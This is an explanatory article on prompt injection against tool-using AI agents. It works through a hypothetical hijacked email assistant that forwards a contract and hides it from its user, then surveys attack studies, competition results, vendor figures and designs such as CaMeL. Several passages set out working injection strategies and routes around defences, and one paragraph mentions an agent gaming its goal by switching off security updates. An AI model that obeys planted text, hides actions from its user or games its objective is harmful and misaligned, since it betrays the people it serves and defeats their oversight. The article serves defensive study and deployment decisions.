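# Should AI agents with real-world tools be deployed when prompt injection cannot be fully prevented?

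## What is prompt injection, and why does it matter more when a model can act?

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. The attacker writes text that makes the model serve the attacker's aims instead of its user's. The attacker does not need access to the software. They can plant the text in a web page, an email or a shared file and wait for someone's AI system to read it.

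The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) described a version in which the attacker plants instructions in material the model will read. They named it indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing chatbot, among other systems. Until then, they pointed out, people had assumed that only the person typing to a model could carry out the attack. Once a product passes web pages or emails to a model, anyone who can write a page or an email can reach that model too. "Prompt injection" here means this indirect kind.

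An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, with little or no human step in between. A tool is a function that reads or changes something outside the model, such as one that searches a mailbox, makes a payment or runs a program. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, an industry brief published in June 2026, says the term has no settled definition and loosely defines an agent as a system that pursues a goal for its user with the help of outside tools. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber security agencies from five countries wrote together, draws a similar distinction between generative AI, which makes text or images for a person to use, and agentic AI, which goes on to take the action itself.

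Untrusted content is anything the agent reads that someone other than its user or operator could have written. For an agent that handles email, this includes most of the inbox.

### An email assistant forwards a contract

Suppose Maria runs a small architecture practice and uses an email assistant that can read new messages, search her whole mailbox and send mail from her address. She asks it to summarise her unread mail.

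The model reaches the mailbox through an ordinary program that developers call the harness. The harness first sends the model a text containing the developer's standing instructions, a description of the three tools and Maria's request. The model responds with a call to the reading tool. The harness then fetches five unread messages, adds their full text to the end of what the model has already received, and sends everything back to the model for the next step.

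Four of the messages are ordinary. The fifth comes from an address Maria has never dealt with, and she sees only a short question about an invoice. Below it, the sender has added a paragraph for the assistant in white text on a white background. In this paragraph, presented as routine office procedure, the sender asks the assistant to send the latest signed contract with a certain client to an outside address and not to mention this in the summary.

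The model now has one long sequence of text, with the developer's instructions at the top, Maria's sentence after them, and a stranger's request near the bottom. Labels mark where the messages begin and end, but otherwise the stranger's request and Maria's sentence are both just text in that sequence.

If the model makes a mistake, it does so at the next step. It should output a summary, ideally with a warning about the fifth message. If it instead calls the search tool to find the contract, the agent has been hijacked, meaning that it is now carrying out the attacker's aim. The harness allows the call because Maria gave the assistant permission to search her mail. Once the search returns the contract, the model calls the sending tool and the contract is sent, without anyone guessing a password or exploiting a bug in the mail program.

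Maria sees a summary of five messages, one of them a question about an invoice. She might find the forwarded contract if she checked her sent folder. The provider's records show an authorised assistant sending mail from her account during a task she had set. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe the same difficulty in a scenario about a procurement agent, where the logs look legitimate because the agent acts under a trusted identity, which delays detection.

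OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives a nearly identical hypothetical, in which a user asks for a summary of unread email and the agent forwards tax documents to an attacker. The post also reports a demonstration from OpenAI's own testing of Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent. OpenAI had trained a model to search for injections that worked against Atlas, and one that it found was an email directing the agent to resign on the user's behalf. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI used the result to train a more resistant version. Models do not follow injected instructions every time, and measured rates vary widely with the model and the attacker's effort.

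### The same email, without the tools

Now suppose that Maria pastes the five messages, including the hidden paragraph, into a chatbot with no tools. The model receives much the same text as before and can make the same mistake, but it can only produce words on her screen because it cannot search her mailbox or send anything. At worst, it claims to have forwarded a contract it never had, or gives her a false account of the fifth message.

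Prompt injection can do harm even when a model can only produce text. According to Greshake and colleagues, an attacker could make such a model give false summaries, hide sources, present scam sites as trustworthy, and ask for the user's passwords. These attacks all depend on the user believing the model and acting on what it says, which gives her a chance to notice, whereas an agent with tools can take the harmful action itself.

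"No tools" has to be taken strictly, though, because some products that look like plain chatbots can still send data out, whether or not their makers think of that ability as a tool. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that loading an image from an outside address, or offering the user a link to click, can be enough to carry stolen information to an attacker.

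Most real systems fall somewhere between the bare chatbot and Maria's assistant, and small changes in the tools make large differences to the damage. If Maria's assistant cannot send email, the contract stays in her mailbox, though the summary may still be wrong. If it can write only to people already in her address book, it cannot send the contract to the attacker. If it can make payments, the attacker could use the hidden paragraph to request money. The Frontier Model Forum notes that an injection that achieves little against a file-handling agent with narrow permissions in an isolated environment could expose data or alter systems if the agent has broad access and stored passwords. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes one injection that leads a flat-hunting assistant to recommend a worse flat and another that leads an email agent to hand over bank statements.

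OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses the security terms "source" and "sink" for the two things an attacker needs. A source is a way to influence the system, and a sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Willison finds that data theft requires three things together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Maria's assistant has all three. Her chatbot has the untrusted content and any private data she pastes in, but it can't communicate with the outside.

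### Why the model has no boundary between instructions and data

The obvious reaction to Maria's case is that the assistant should read emails but never take orders from them. Ordinary software routinely separates data from instructions, and an older attack shows how.

Many websites keep their records in a database and query it in a language called SQL. Suppose a site looks up customers by surname, and its programmer builds each query by pasting whatever the visitor typed into a command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a surname can then change what the command does, and perhaps read or alter the entire database. This attack is called SQL injection, and parameterised queries prevent it. The programmer gives the database a command with an empty slot and supplies the visitor's text separately, as a value for the slot. The visitor's text can no longer change the structure of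 the command, so the database searches for a fragment of SQL as if it were a surname and finds no match.

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection because he saw the same underlying problem in both, the mixing of trusted and untrusted text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025, David C accepts that the two look alike. In his example, a job candidate hides text telling a recruiter's CV-scoring system to approve the application. But he calls the comparison dangerous because it leads engineers to expect the same cure. Programmers can enforce the separation between commands and values in a database because the engine handles them differently. They can't do this inside a language model, which predicts a likely next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, including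 the developer's instructions, Maria's request and the stranger's paragraph.

Developers tag each stretch of text in a modern system as the developer's, the user's, the model's own earlier output or the result of a tool, and they train models to give these different weight. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained a classifier to detect, from a model's internal activity, which tag surrounds a passage. They trained it on identical passages placed inside every kind of tag, so that it could learn only the effect of the tag itself. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening. With correct tags, the classifier gave the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The figure was 83% when the researchers removed all the tags, and 85% when they put the whole conversation inside user tags. In this test, the model identified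 its reasoning by the style of the text, and the tags made almost no difference.

Those figures come from a single conversation and one small open model, gpt-oss-20b, though Ye and colleagues report a similar pattern in other models. The method also needs access to a model's internal activity, which outsiders do not have for most commercial systems. Still, the results fit the account in the NCSC post. David C lists the usual remedies (detecting injections, training models to put real instructions first, marking data as data) and regards them all as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks one. A trained model may keep the two apart most of the time, but this is a learned tendency, whereas a parameterised query forces the database to keep them apart every time.

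Sometimes users also want an assistant to follow instructions in a message from outside. Maria might ask hers to work through the list of corrections in a client's email, and a filter that stripped every instruction out of incoming mail would block that sensible request. The assistant needs to judge whether Maria would want a particular instruction followed, and it often can't tell from the wording alone.

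### The confused deputy

The NCSC post instead compares prompt injection to what computer scientists call the confused deputy problem. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that turns source code into working software, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler had permission to write files in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory, and one customer named it as the output file. The operating system checked that the compiler was allowed to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

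The customer didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and the customer got it to use that permission for him. Hardy argued that this happened because the compiler had authority from both the company and the customer, and had no way to indicate which it was using for a given action. He proposed combining a file's name and the permission to write to it in a single object, which he called a capability. A customer who wants output in a certain file then has to hand over the permission along with the name.

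Maria's assistant is in the same position as the compiler, because the assistant can search her mailbox and send mail as her, but the stranger cannot. David C argues that a classical confused deputy can be fixed, but that language models, as developers build them today, are "inherently confusable". He concludes that designers should reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack rather than expect a complete fix. To estimate the impact, he suggests assuming that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call, and asking what the worst outcome would be. For Maria, that would be a stranger reading her mail and writing to her clients in her name.

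In its March 2026 post, OpenAI instead compares an agent to a customer support employee who can grant refunds and who hears false stories from customers all day. The employer expects some of those stories to work, so it limits the refunds any one customer can get. This comparison is less gloomy than the confused deputy, since people can learn to spot fraud. The practical advice is much the same, because in both accounts the designer has to plan for the times when deception succeeds.

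### Jailbreaks and accidents

People often use "prompt injection" to describe a user talking a model out of its own safety rules, for example to get instructions for making a weapon. Willison calls that jailbreaking and insists on keeping the two terms separate. The Frontier Model Forum uses "prompt injection" more loosely and counts malicious input from the user as "direct" prompt injection. The distinction matters because the two attacks harm different people. A jailbreaking user is the attacker, and the model's maker or some third party bears the consequences, whereas in Maria's case the user is honest and is the victim. Willison complains that developers who confuse the two dismiss injection as an embarrassment for the model's maker, when their own customers' data is at risk.

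Agents also do damage when there is no attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which switches off security updates because they require restarts. Engineers call this specification gaming, where an agent meets its goal as written but defeats the purpose. An agent may also misunderstand a vague request. A filter that looks for planted instructions doesn't help in these cases, because there are none to find. Tight limits on what the agent can do help against both attacks and accidents, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that several of the measures it describes for attacks may also prevent accidents.

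### The choices

Developers, the organisations that use agents and the governments that regulate them have roughly four options, given that no known defence stops every injection.

- **Withhold all such agents.** Nobody releases or uses an agent that both reads untrusted content and acts through tools until a stated condition is met, such as a defence that holds in every case. This would rule out Maria's assistant, and also a far more modest one that could only add appointments to her calendar.
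- **Withhold some.** The ban covers only a class of agents or uses where the possible harm is too great. Analysts at the research firm Gartner took this line when they warned companies to ban AI browsers, as ITPro reported, and David C allows that some uses may not suit language models at all.
- **Restrict them.** Agents go into use, but only for certain tasks, with certain data, or with a person approving the actions that matter. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access.
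- **Deploy them and rely on defences.** The developer releases a general-purpose agent, keeps looking for new attacks, and accepts the residual risk, meaning the chance and size of the harm that remains after all the defences are in place. OpenAI runs Atlas largely on this basis, while stating that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

OpenAI offers Atlas for general use, but it designed the agent to ask for confirmation before completing a purchase or sending an email. It also advises users to keep the agent logged out of their accounts when a task doesn't need them.

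## How well do models and filters resist injection now?

OpenAI's decision to offer Atlas for general use depends on defences that stop most injections, though not all. The remaining risk depends on how often attacks get through, which researchers measure with an attack success rate, the share of attempts that make the agent do what the attacker wanted under stated test conditions. The rate can vary enormously with those conditions. A defence may stop nearly every attack on a published list but almost no adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows about the defence and keeps rewriting the text until it works.

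This section covers model-level defences, which try to stop the model from following planted text. They are the remedies David C lists (training, marking and detection) and automated attackers like the one OpenAI used on Atlas.

### Twelve published defences under adaptive attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They tested ten defences against injections and the other two against jailbreaks.

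Their automated attack repeatedly proposed injections, observed how the defended model responded, and revised the most promising attempts. In one version, a language model wrote the revisions. In another, the researchers trained the attacking model itself, rewarding it for attempts that came closer to working. They also ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people tried to break defences by hand. The automated attackers had plenty of computing power and many tries at each scenario. A rate of 95% in this study therefore means that in 95% of scenarios the search eventually found an injection that worked, not that 95% of the injections worked.

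Developers can train the model itself to rank instructions by source. In the training examples, text from a low-ranking source, such as a web page, conflicts with the user's or the developer's instructions, and the model learns to follow the higher-ranking source. Two of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, StruQ and MetaSecAlign, use models trained on examples of planted instructions. MetaSecAlign had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated agent tasks with ready-made attacks. Nasr and colleagues raised it to 96%. Their attacks on StruQ succeeded in every case they tried, mostly by imitating a message from the system's developer. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models recognise the source of a passage largely by its style.

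Marking changes the text the model receives without changing the model itself. In spotlighting, the developer puts markers around text so that the model can distinguish trusted from untrusted content, and instructs it to follow the trusted part. Microsoft uses spotlighting along with a detector called Prompt Shields, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. A related method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted content. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two methods, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

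One injection that beat prompt sandwiching presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before doing what the user asked. In Maria's inbox, that might be an email claiming that the assistant must register the contract with an outside address before summarising anything. Repeating Maria's request at the end doesn't help much, because the planted step appears to serve that request.

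A detector is a separate model that reads the incoming text, or the main model's output, and blocks anything it classifies as an attack. Developers like detectors because adding one requires no retraining. Nasr and colleagues tested four, and their search succeeded more than 90% of the time against three and 71% against the fourth, PIGuard. Many of the successful injections looked like ordinary office notes and made no obvious attempt to override the user. A stricter detector might catch more of these, but it would also block more harmless mail, and the detectors already raised more false alarms than the other defences.

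Two further defences depended on keeping something secret from the attacker. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from the untrusted content, since the second run didn't include the user's request. The search beat MELON 76% of the time when given no details of how it worked. Adding those details raised the rate to 95%, using injections that told the model to behave innocently whenever its task was to summarise.

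These figures probably overstate what most real attackers could do, since few can watch a detector's confidence score change as they edit an email. Nasr and colleagues also warn that the defences were tested on different benchmarks, so their rates can't be used to rank them. They still see some use for detectors, which are easy to deploy and stop unsophisticated attacks. But the study casts serious doubt on the near-zero rates that the designers had published, because the attackers who matter will try again after a failure.

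### Training against an automated attacker

StruQ and MetaSecAlign were both trained on attacks prepared in advance. Nasr and colleagues argue, from a decade of similar work on image classifiers, that this kind of training fails against new attacks. Meaningful robustness has come from training in which an attacker keeps producing new attacks against the current version of the model, but it extends only to the kinds of attack that the attacker can produce.

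OpenAI now trains its models this way with an automated attacker called GPT-Red. It trained GPT-Red through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. In OpenAI's tests with GPT-Red, indirect injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in 3.77% of attempts. The equivalent figure for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is 0.21%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, gives these results as successful defence rates of 96.23% and 99.79%.

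That is a large improvement, but the test used the same family of attacker as the training, so it gives OpenAI little evidence about injections that GPT-Red would never write. People may still find those. Nasr and colleagues compared their automated search with human contestants on a subset of scenarios. The search succeeded 69% of the time, while the contestants collectively succeeded in every scenario.

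OpenAI's earlier tests had a more basic weakness. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, the company reported only how well the model resisted known attacks on connectors, which link a model to outside services. OpenAI has since dropped that test because recent models score too well for it to tell them apart.

### The public competition

The security firm Gray Swan AI, with government institutes and several model developers, ran a public competition in which people tried to hijack agents with their own injections. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. About 3.2% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded.

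Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents with tools for shopping, health care, finance and similar work, 15 involved coding agents, and 8 involved agents that operate a screen with a mouse and keyboard. In each scenario, the organisers set up an ordinary task and let the participant fill in one piece of outside content, such as an email or a comment in a code file. The harmful action was always closely related to the task. In one scenario, the user asks about urgent emails, and the attacker has to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

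In most scenarios, participants had to make the agent take the harmful action and give a final reply that showed no sign that anything had gone wrong. A program checked for the harmful tool call, and a language model graded the reply. The organisers required concealment because users tend to read the reply and not the record of what the agent did, just as Maria read her summary and did not check her sent folder.

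All 13 models failed sometimes. Claude Opus 4.5 failed least often, in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed most often, in 8.5% of about 19,600. Participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios, excluding four trial ones, and Opus 4.5 in 13. Agents with ordinary tools failed more often on average (4.8%) than screen-operating agents (3.1%) or coding agents (2.5%). Dziemian and colleagues found no significant relation between a model's scores on hard science questions and its resistance to injection. The developer's training seemed to matter more, although training a model specifically to resist injection did not guarantee that it would. Meta built SecAlign-70B for this purpose, but it was among the open-weight models that Dziemian and colleagues describe as generally less robust.

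These rates are lower than the rates of harmful action because an attack counts only if the assistant also conceals it. A contract sent out of Maria's mailbox is leaked even if the assistant tells her afterwards. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply then passed the concealment grading about half the time, which gives the 8.5%. Opus 4.5 passed in only 24% of such cases, so it must have taken the harmful action about four times as often as its headline rate, or in roughly 2% of attempts.

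Dziemian and colleagues warn that their rates are an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability, not an estimate of how often attacks succeed in the real world. Participants saw the whole conversation before writing their attacks and knew exactly which tool call they had to produce. A stranger writing to Maria would have to guess what tools her assistant has and what she asked it to do. The competition also tested the models without their default filters, which the organisers had asked vendors to switch off.

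The bound is loose, though. The rates average over everyone who took part, including beginners, and a skilled attacker with good material can do better. When the organisers reran a selection of 2,679 successful attacks against every model, 2.5% succeeded against Opus 4.5, five times the rate in the competition, and 45% succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because each attack was limited to a single turn, the rates also exclude attackers who read the agent's response and then write a second message.

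The reruns also showed that an attack that breaks one model can work on many others. The 44 attacks in the sample that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks, which told the model that it was inside a simulation with its own control panel, worked in 21 scenarios and on 9 models. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that developers cannot rely on training alone and also need protections in the software around the model.

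### Newer models in the developers' own tests

Newer models from the makers of Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have done better. Gemini 3 Pro, which the organisers added for the reruns, failed to resist 16% of the selected attacks. Gray Swan has kept collecting attacks, and developers now use its collection to test new models.

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra gives an estimated attack success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts per scenario, on 1,810 attacks that Gray Swan selected from competitions in the first half of 2026. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 27.0%. OpenAI describes the version of Astra that Gray Swan tested as "safeguards-enabled", so the 8.5% is the rate for the model and its safeguards together.

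In a Gray Swan test, attacks on Anthropic's Opus 5, from July 2026, succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15, according to the system card passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The rates for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, were 0.5% and 5.5%. Comparisons are sound only within one company's card, because Anthropic and OpenAI evidently did not run quite the same test. For GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts, Anthropic's card reports 20.0% and OpenAI's reports 27.0%. Anthropic's 2.0% for Opus 5 and OpenAI's 8.5% for Astra therefore don't show that Opus 5 is four times as safe.

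The same model's failure rate can vary widely with the attacks it faces and the kind of agent it runs. Opus 4.5 failed in 0.5% of competition attempts, but The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that it failed 4.7% of the time on the first try in a benchmark of attacks that Gray Swan considered very strong. VentureBeat describes a test of Opus 4.6 in which all 200 injection attempts failed when the model worked in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a screen, with extended reasoning on and without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

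The best results come from agents that run inside their developer's own software with several defences active. According to VentureBeat's account of Anthropic's figures, attackers hijacked a browser agent based on Opus 4.8 in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. When Anthropic kept the safeguards on and also turned off the model's extended reasoning, the rate fell to zero in all 129 test environments. Anthropic reports that no browser attack succeeded against Opus 5 across 129 scenarios, a result The Decoder covered under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

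The result covers only Anthropic's own software and a fixed number of scenarios, and a company that builds its own agent on Opus 5 doesn't automatically get the same protections. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, quoted in ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card*, attributes an injection success rate of about zero in the company's coding agent to the combination of the model's training, probes that look for injections, and a feature called Auto Mode. The drop from 31.5% to 0.5% for Opus 4.8 suggests that layers outside the model can block many of the injections it would not resist alone. Anthropic's earlier post about Opus 4.5, *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, called injection "far from a solved problem".

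OpenAI has published an unusually detailed test of an agent much like Maria's. In late September 2026 it launched dots, always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra, read email and messages, and follow up on tasks without waiting for a request. In one test, each simulated agent received 500 emails, including 166 attacks written by GPT-Red. OpenAI recorded no successes among the 16,600 attack emails sent across 100 runs. In a second test, GPT-Red repeatedly revised a single email, using the agent's responses as feedback, and failed in all 2,638 valid attempts.

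The attacker in these tests had advantages that a stranger would lack, including descriptions of the agent's tools and the policy on when the agent must ask its user for confirmation. None of the 2,638 attempts succeeded, but if they were independent, a true success rate of 0.1% would still produce that result about 7% of the time. GPT-Red also had limits here. Human testers found weaknesses in how the agents handled sensitive information and sought confirmation, and OpenAI changed its confirmation policy in response. OpenAI acknowledges that known vulnerabilities remain but considers the launch appropriate because the remaining attacks typically took a lot of preparation, needed either a very permissive user or advanced techniques across several services, and were often hard to repeat.

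### What happens when an attacker keeps trying

An attacker who fails with one email can send another at almost no cost, so a low rate per attempt may not protect anyone for long. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p. It then fails with probability 1 − p, and if the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

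1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt has an independent 0.5% chance of success, the rate for Opus 4.5 in the competition, the chance of at least one success is about 5% after 10 attempts, 39% after 100 and more than 99% after 1,000.

Several published tests report rates for both single and repeated attempts, so they can be used to check the formula. The rows below allow measured rates to be compared with predicted ones, but they come from different tests and are not suitable for comparing models.

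| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts, measured | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, very strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, very strong attacks | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan attacks | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan attacks | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |
| Opus 4.6 operating a screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | over 99.9% |

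The formula overestimates how often attacks succeed in every row, and by a wide margin when there are many attempts. Safeguards lower the success rate over many attempts further, but even with them on, attacks on the screen-operating agent in the last row still succeeded within 200 attempts 57.1% of the time.

Part of the gap comes from differences between scenarios. Suppose half of all scenarios are completely safe, and each attack on the other half has a 1% chance of success. The average success rate is 0.5% per attempt, but after 100 attempts on each scenario, the attacker has succeeded in about 32% of them, rather than the 39% expected if every scenario had a 0.5% rate. More attempts can never raise the figure above 50%.

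Attempts also resemble one another. If an injection fails, a lightly edited copy will often fail for the same reason, so the second attempt raises the chance of success by less than the formula assumes. Successes tend to repeat too. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had worked against the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again on the model they had originally broken. Luck plays some part in whether an injection works, but much depends on its text.

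Learning has the opposite effect, because a person who sees how an agent responded can write a better injection next time. The probability of success then rises with each attempt instead of staying at p. Partway through the competition, successes against some models began to come faster. For two of them, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, the sharpest rises coincided with the discovery of attack templates that also worked in other scenarios and against other models. Outside a test, an attacker usually gets much less feedback. Someone who emails Maria's assistant may learn only whether the contract arrives, and Maria or her email provider may block the address after the third strange message.

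The calculation changes when an attacker writes once to many people instead of many times to one person. If an injection has a 0.5% chance of working against each of 10,000 agents, the attacker can expect an average of 50 successes, whether or not the outcomes are independent. Dependence changes the spread around that average. Thousands of users may have agents that run on the same model, so an injection that works on one agent is likely to work on many others, while most injections will work on almost none. The average of 50 could therefore consist of many campaigns that achieve nothing and an occasional one that hijacks thousands of agents before the developer notices and retrains the model or blocks the text.

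## Can software around the model make injection harmless?

System-level defences use ordinary software around the model to restrict what the agent can do, even after an attacker has hijacked it. If they work well enough, much of the case for withholding agents disappears, because it matters less that nobody can train a model to resist every injection.

The simplest safeguard is a fixed check on each action. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly describes a purchasing agent that can approve invoices only up to $50,000, and only from registered vendors. If an injection causes the agent to approve a $1.2 million invoice, the check rejects the payment regardless of why the agent approved it. The check has to be conventional code, since an attacker who can fool one model can probably fool a second model reviewing its decisions.

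Many of Maria's requests don't contain a number that software can check. Whether her assistant should send a contract to a given address depends on who supplied the address and who may see the contract. An ordinary agent keeps no reliable record of either, because it reads everything as one sequence of text. More ambitious designs keep that record outside the model.

### CaMeL on one email task

The best-known of these designs is Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Willison wrote that he had seen "alarmingly little progress" on prompt injection in two and a half years, and described the paper as an exception.

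CaMeL builds on Willison's proposal in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), which divides the work between two models. A privileged model plans the task and can use tools but never reads untrusted content, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools.

Suppose Maria asks her assistant to send the signed Hale Street contract to the structural engineer, whose address is somewhere in last week's emails. The privileged model receives her request and a description of the tools, and nothing else. From these it writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python language, roughly like this:

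```
emails   = search_mail("Hale Street", last_week)
address  = ask_quarantined("Find the engineer's email address", emails)
contract = get_file("Hale Street contract, signed")
send_email(to=address, attachment=contract)
```

A conventional program called the interpreter then runs these lines in order. It fetches the emails and stores them under the name "emails", without showing them to the privileged model. It passes them to the quarantined model, which must return text in the form of an email address. It then fetches the contract and reaches the line that sends it.

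The interpreter also labels each value with its sources and the people who may read it. The contract came from Maria's files, and only Maria and her client may read it. The address came from emails that strangers could have written. A value made from several others inherits all of their sources, and only people who may read every one of those values may read the new one.

Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a rule the developer wrote for that tool. A sensible rule for sending email might require that Maria typed the recipient's address herself, or that the recipient already has permission to read the attachment. Neither is true here, so the interpreter stops. According to TechSpot, CaMeL can then block the action or ask the user to confirm it.

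If one of the emails contains an injection telling the assistant to forward Maria's whole mailbox, the quarantined model may well try to obey, but it has no tool for forwarding email, and the plan has no forwarding step. The injection in Maria's unread mail would fail for the same reason. When she asks only for a summary, the plan has no sending step, so the contract isn't sent.

A cleverer attacker writes that the engineer has a new address, without trying to change the plan. The quarantined model returns that address, and the program runs exactly as the privileged model wrote it. Only the rule on the last line keeps the contract from the attacker. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT* that Debenedetti and colleagues added labels to Willison's design because separating the two models doesn't stop this kind of attack.

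### What CaMeL guarantees

CaMeL's main guarantee is control-flow integrity. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines this as keeping the agent's tool calls within a plan determined by the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Untrusted text can affect which of the plan's existing branches the interpreter takes, but it can't add a new one. CaMeL also enforces the developer's rules on every tool call.

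This is a different kind of protection from a low attack success rate. Nasr and colleagues beat twelve defences by rewriting injections until the model followed them, but rewriting does not help against a planner that never receives the text. If the software works as designed, an attacker cannot add a step to the plan, however many times they try.

However, the guarantee holds only if the user's request is trustworthy and the developer's rules are right. If Maria pastes text from a website into her request, the privileged model will read any injection in that text. CaMeL also enforces whatever rules the developer wrote, including wrong ones. The guarantee doesn't cover whether the answer is true, so an injection can still make the quarantined model produce a false summary, which Maria then reads.

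The labels must also follow every route that information can take through the program. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) found that CaMeL's labels do not. Suppose a program marks a customer as rich, removes the mark if the balance is below some threshold, and then sends an email only if the mark remains. Whether the email goes out reveals whether the balance is below the threshold. CaMeL labels the mark "secret" only if the program removes it, so a rich customer's mark stays public and CaMeL allows the email. An attacker can't write such a program, because the attacker's text never reaches the planner, but the planner could write one by accident. The paper also points out that CaMeL has no mathematical proof covering the programs it generates. CaMeL's designers named such a proof as crucial further work.

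A larger gap opens when agents pass work to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague called Julie. One agent read the database, a second coordinated the work, and a third sent messages. The researchers planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

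The first two agents kept to their plans. But the coordinating agent included the summary, with the planted instruction in it, in its request to the third agent, which treated the entire request as coming from its user. The third agent's planner therefore followed the instruction and added a step that emailed the data to the outsider. CaMeL is supposed to rule out such attacks, but across the benchmark they still succeeded 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent, compared with 12.9% without it. They never succeeded against a version that sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels.

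### How many tasks CaMeL completes

In the revised version of their paper, Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. That would be a small loss in task completion in exchange for the guarantee.

Other researchers got much lower figures for CaMeL. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran it with Claude Haiku 4.5 on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, with no attacks, it completed 49. On 17 of the others, both CaMeL and their own extension of it blocked the plan because it broke a rule. On another 22, both systems allowed the plan, but it didn't do what the user wanted. They think a stronger model would do better on those 22. They did not run the same model without a defence, so their result doesn't show how much CaMeL reduced the number of tasks completed.

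*SecureClaw* (2026) reports an even lower number, with an adapted version of CaMeL completing 29 of the 97 tasks. SecureClaw, the competing system the paper introduces, completed 59. None of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL. The designers of a rival system have little reason to tune CaMeL carefully, so 29 may understate what it can do.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from which rules were active. Garby and colleagues report that switching on CaMeL's rule checks halves the number of banking tasks it completes, so a completion figure for CaMeL means little unless the active rules are reported with it. But this loss may not be inevitable. Garby and colleagues' own agent, with its checks always on, did about as well on the banking tasks as CaMeL did with its checks off, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

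### Labels without a fixed plan

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Fides, a Microsoft system that uses similar labels but lets the agent plan one step at a time. Information-flow control is an established computer security technique in which each piece of data carries one label for how secret it is and another for how far it can be trusted. Software checks these labels whenever data moves.

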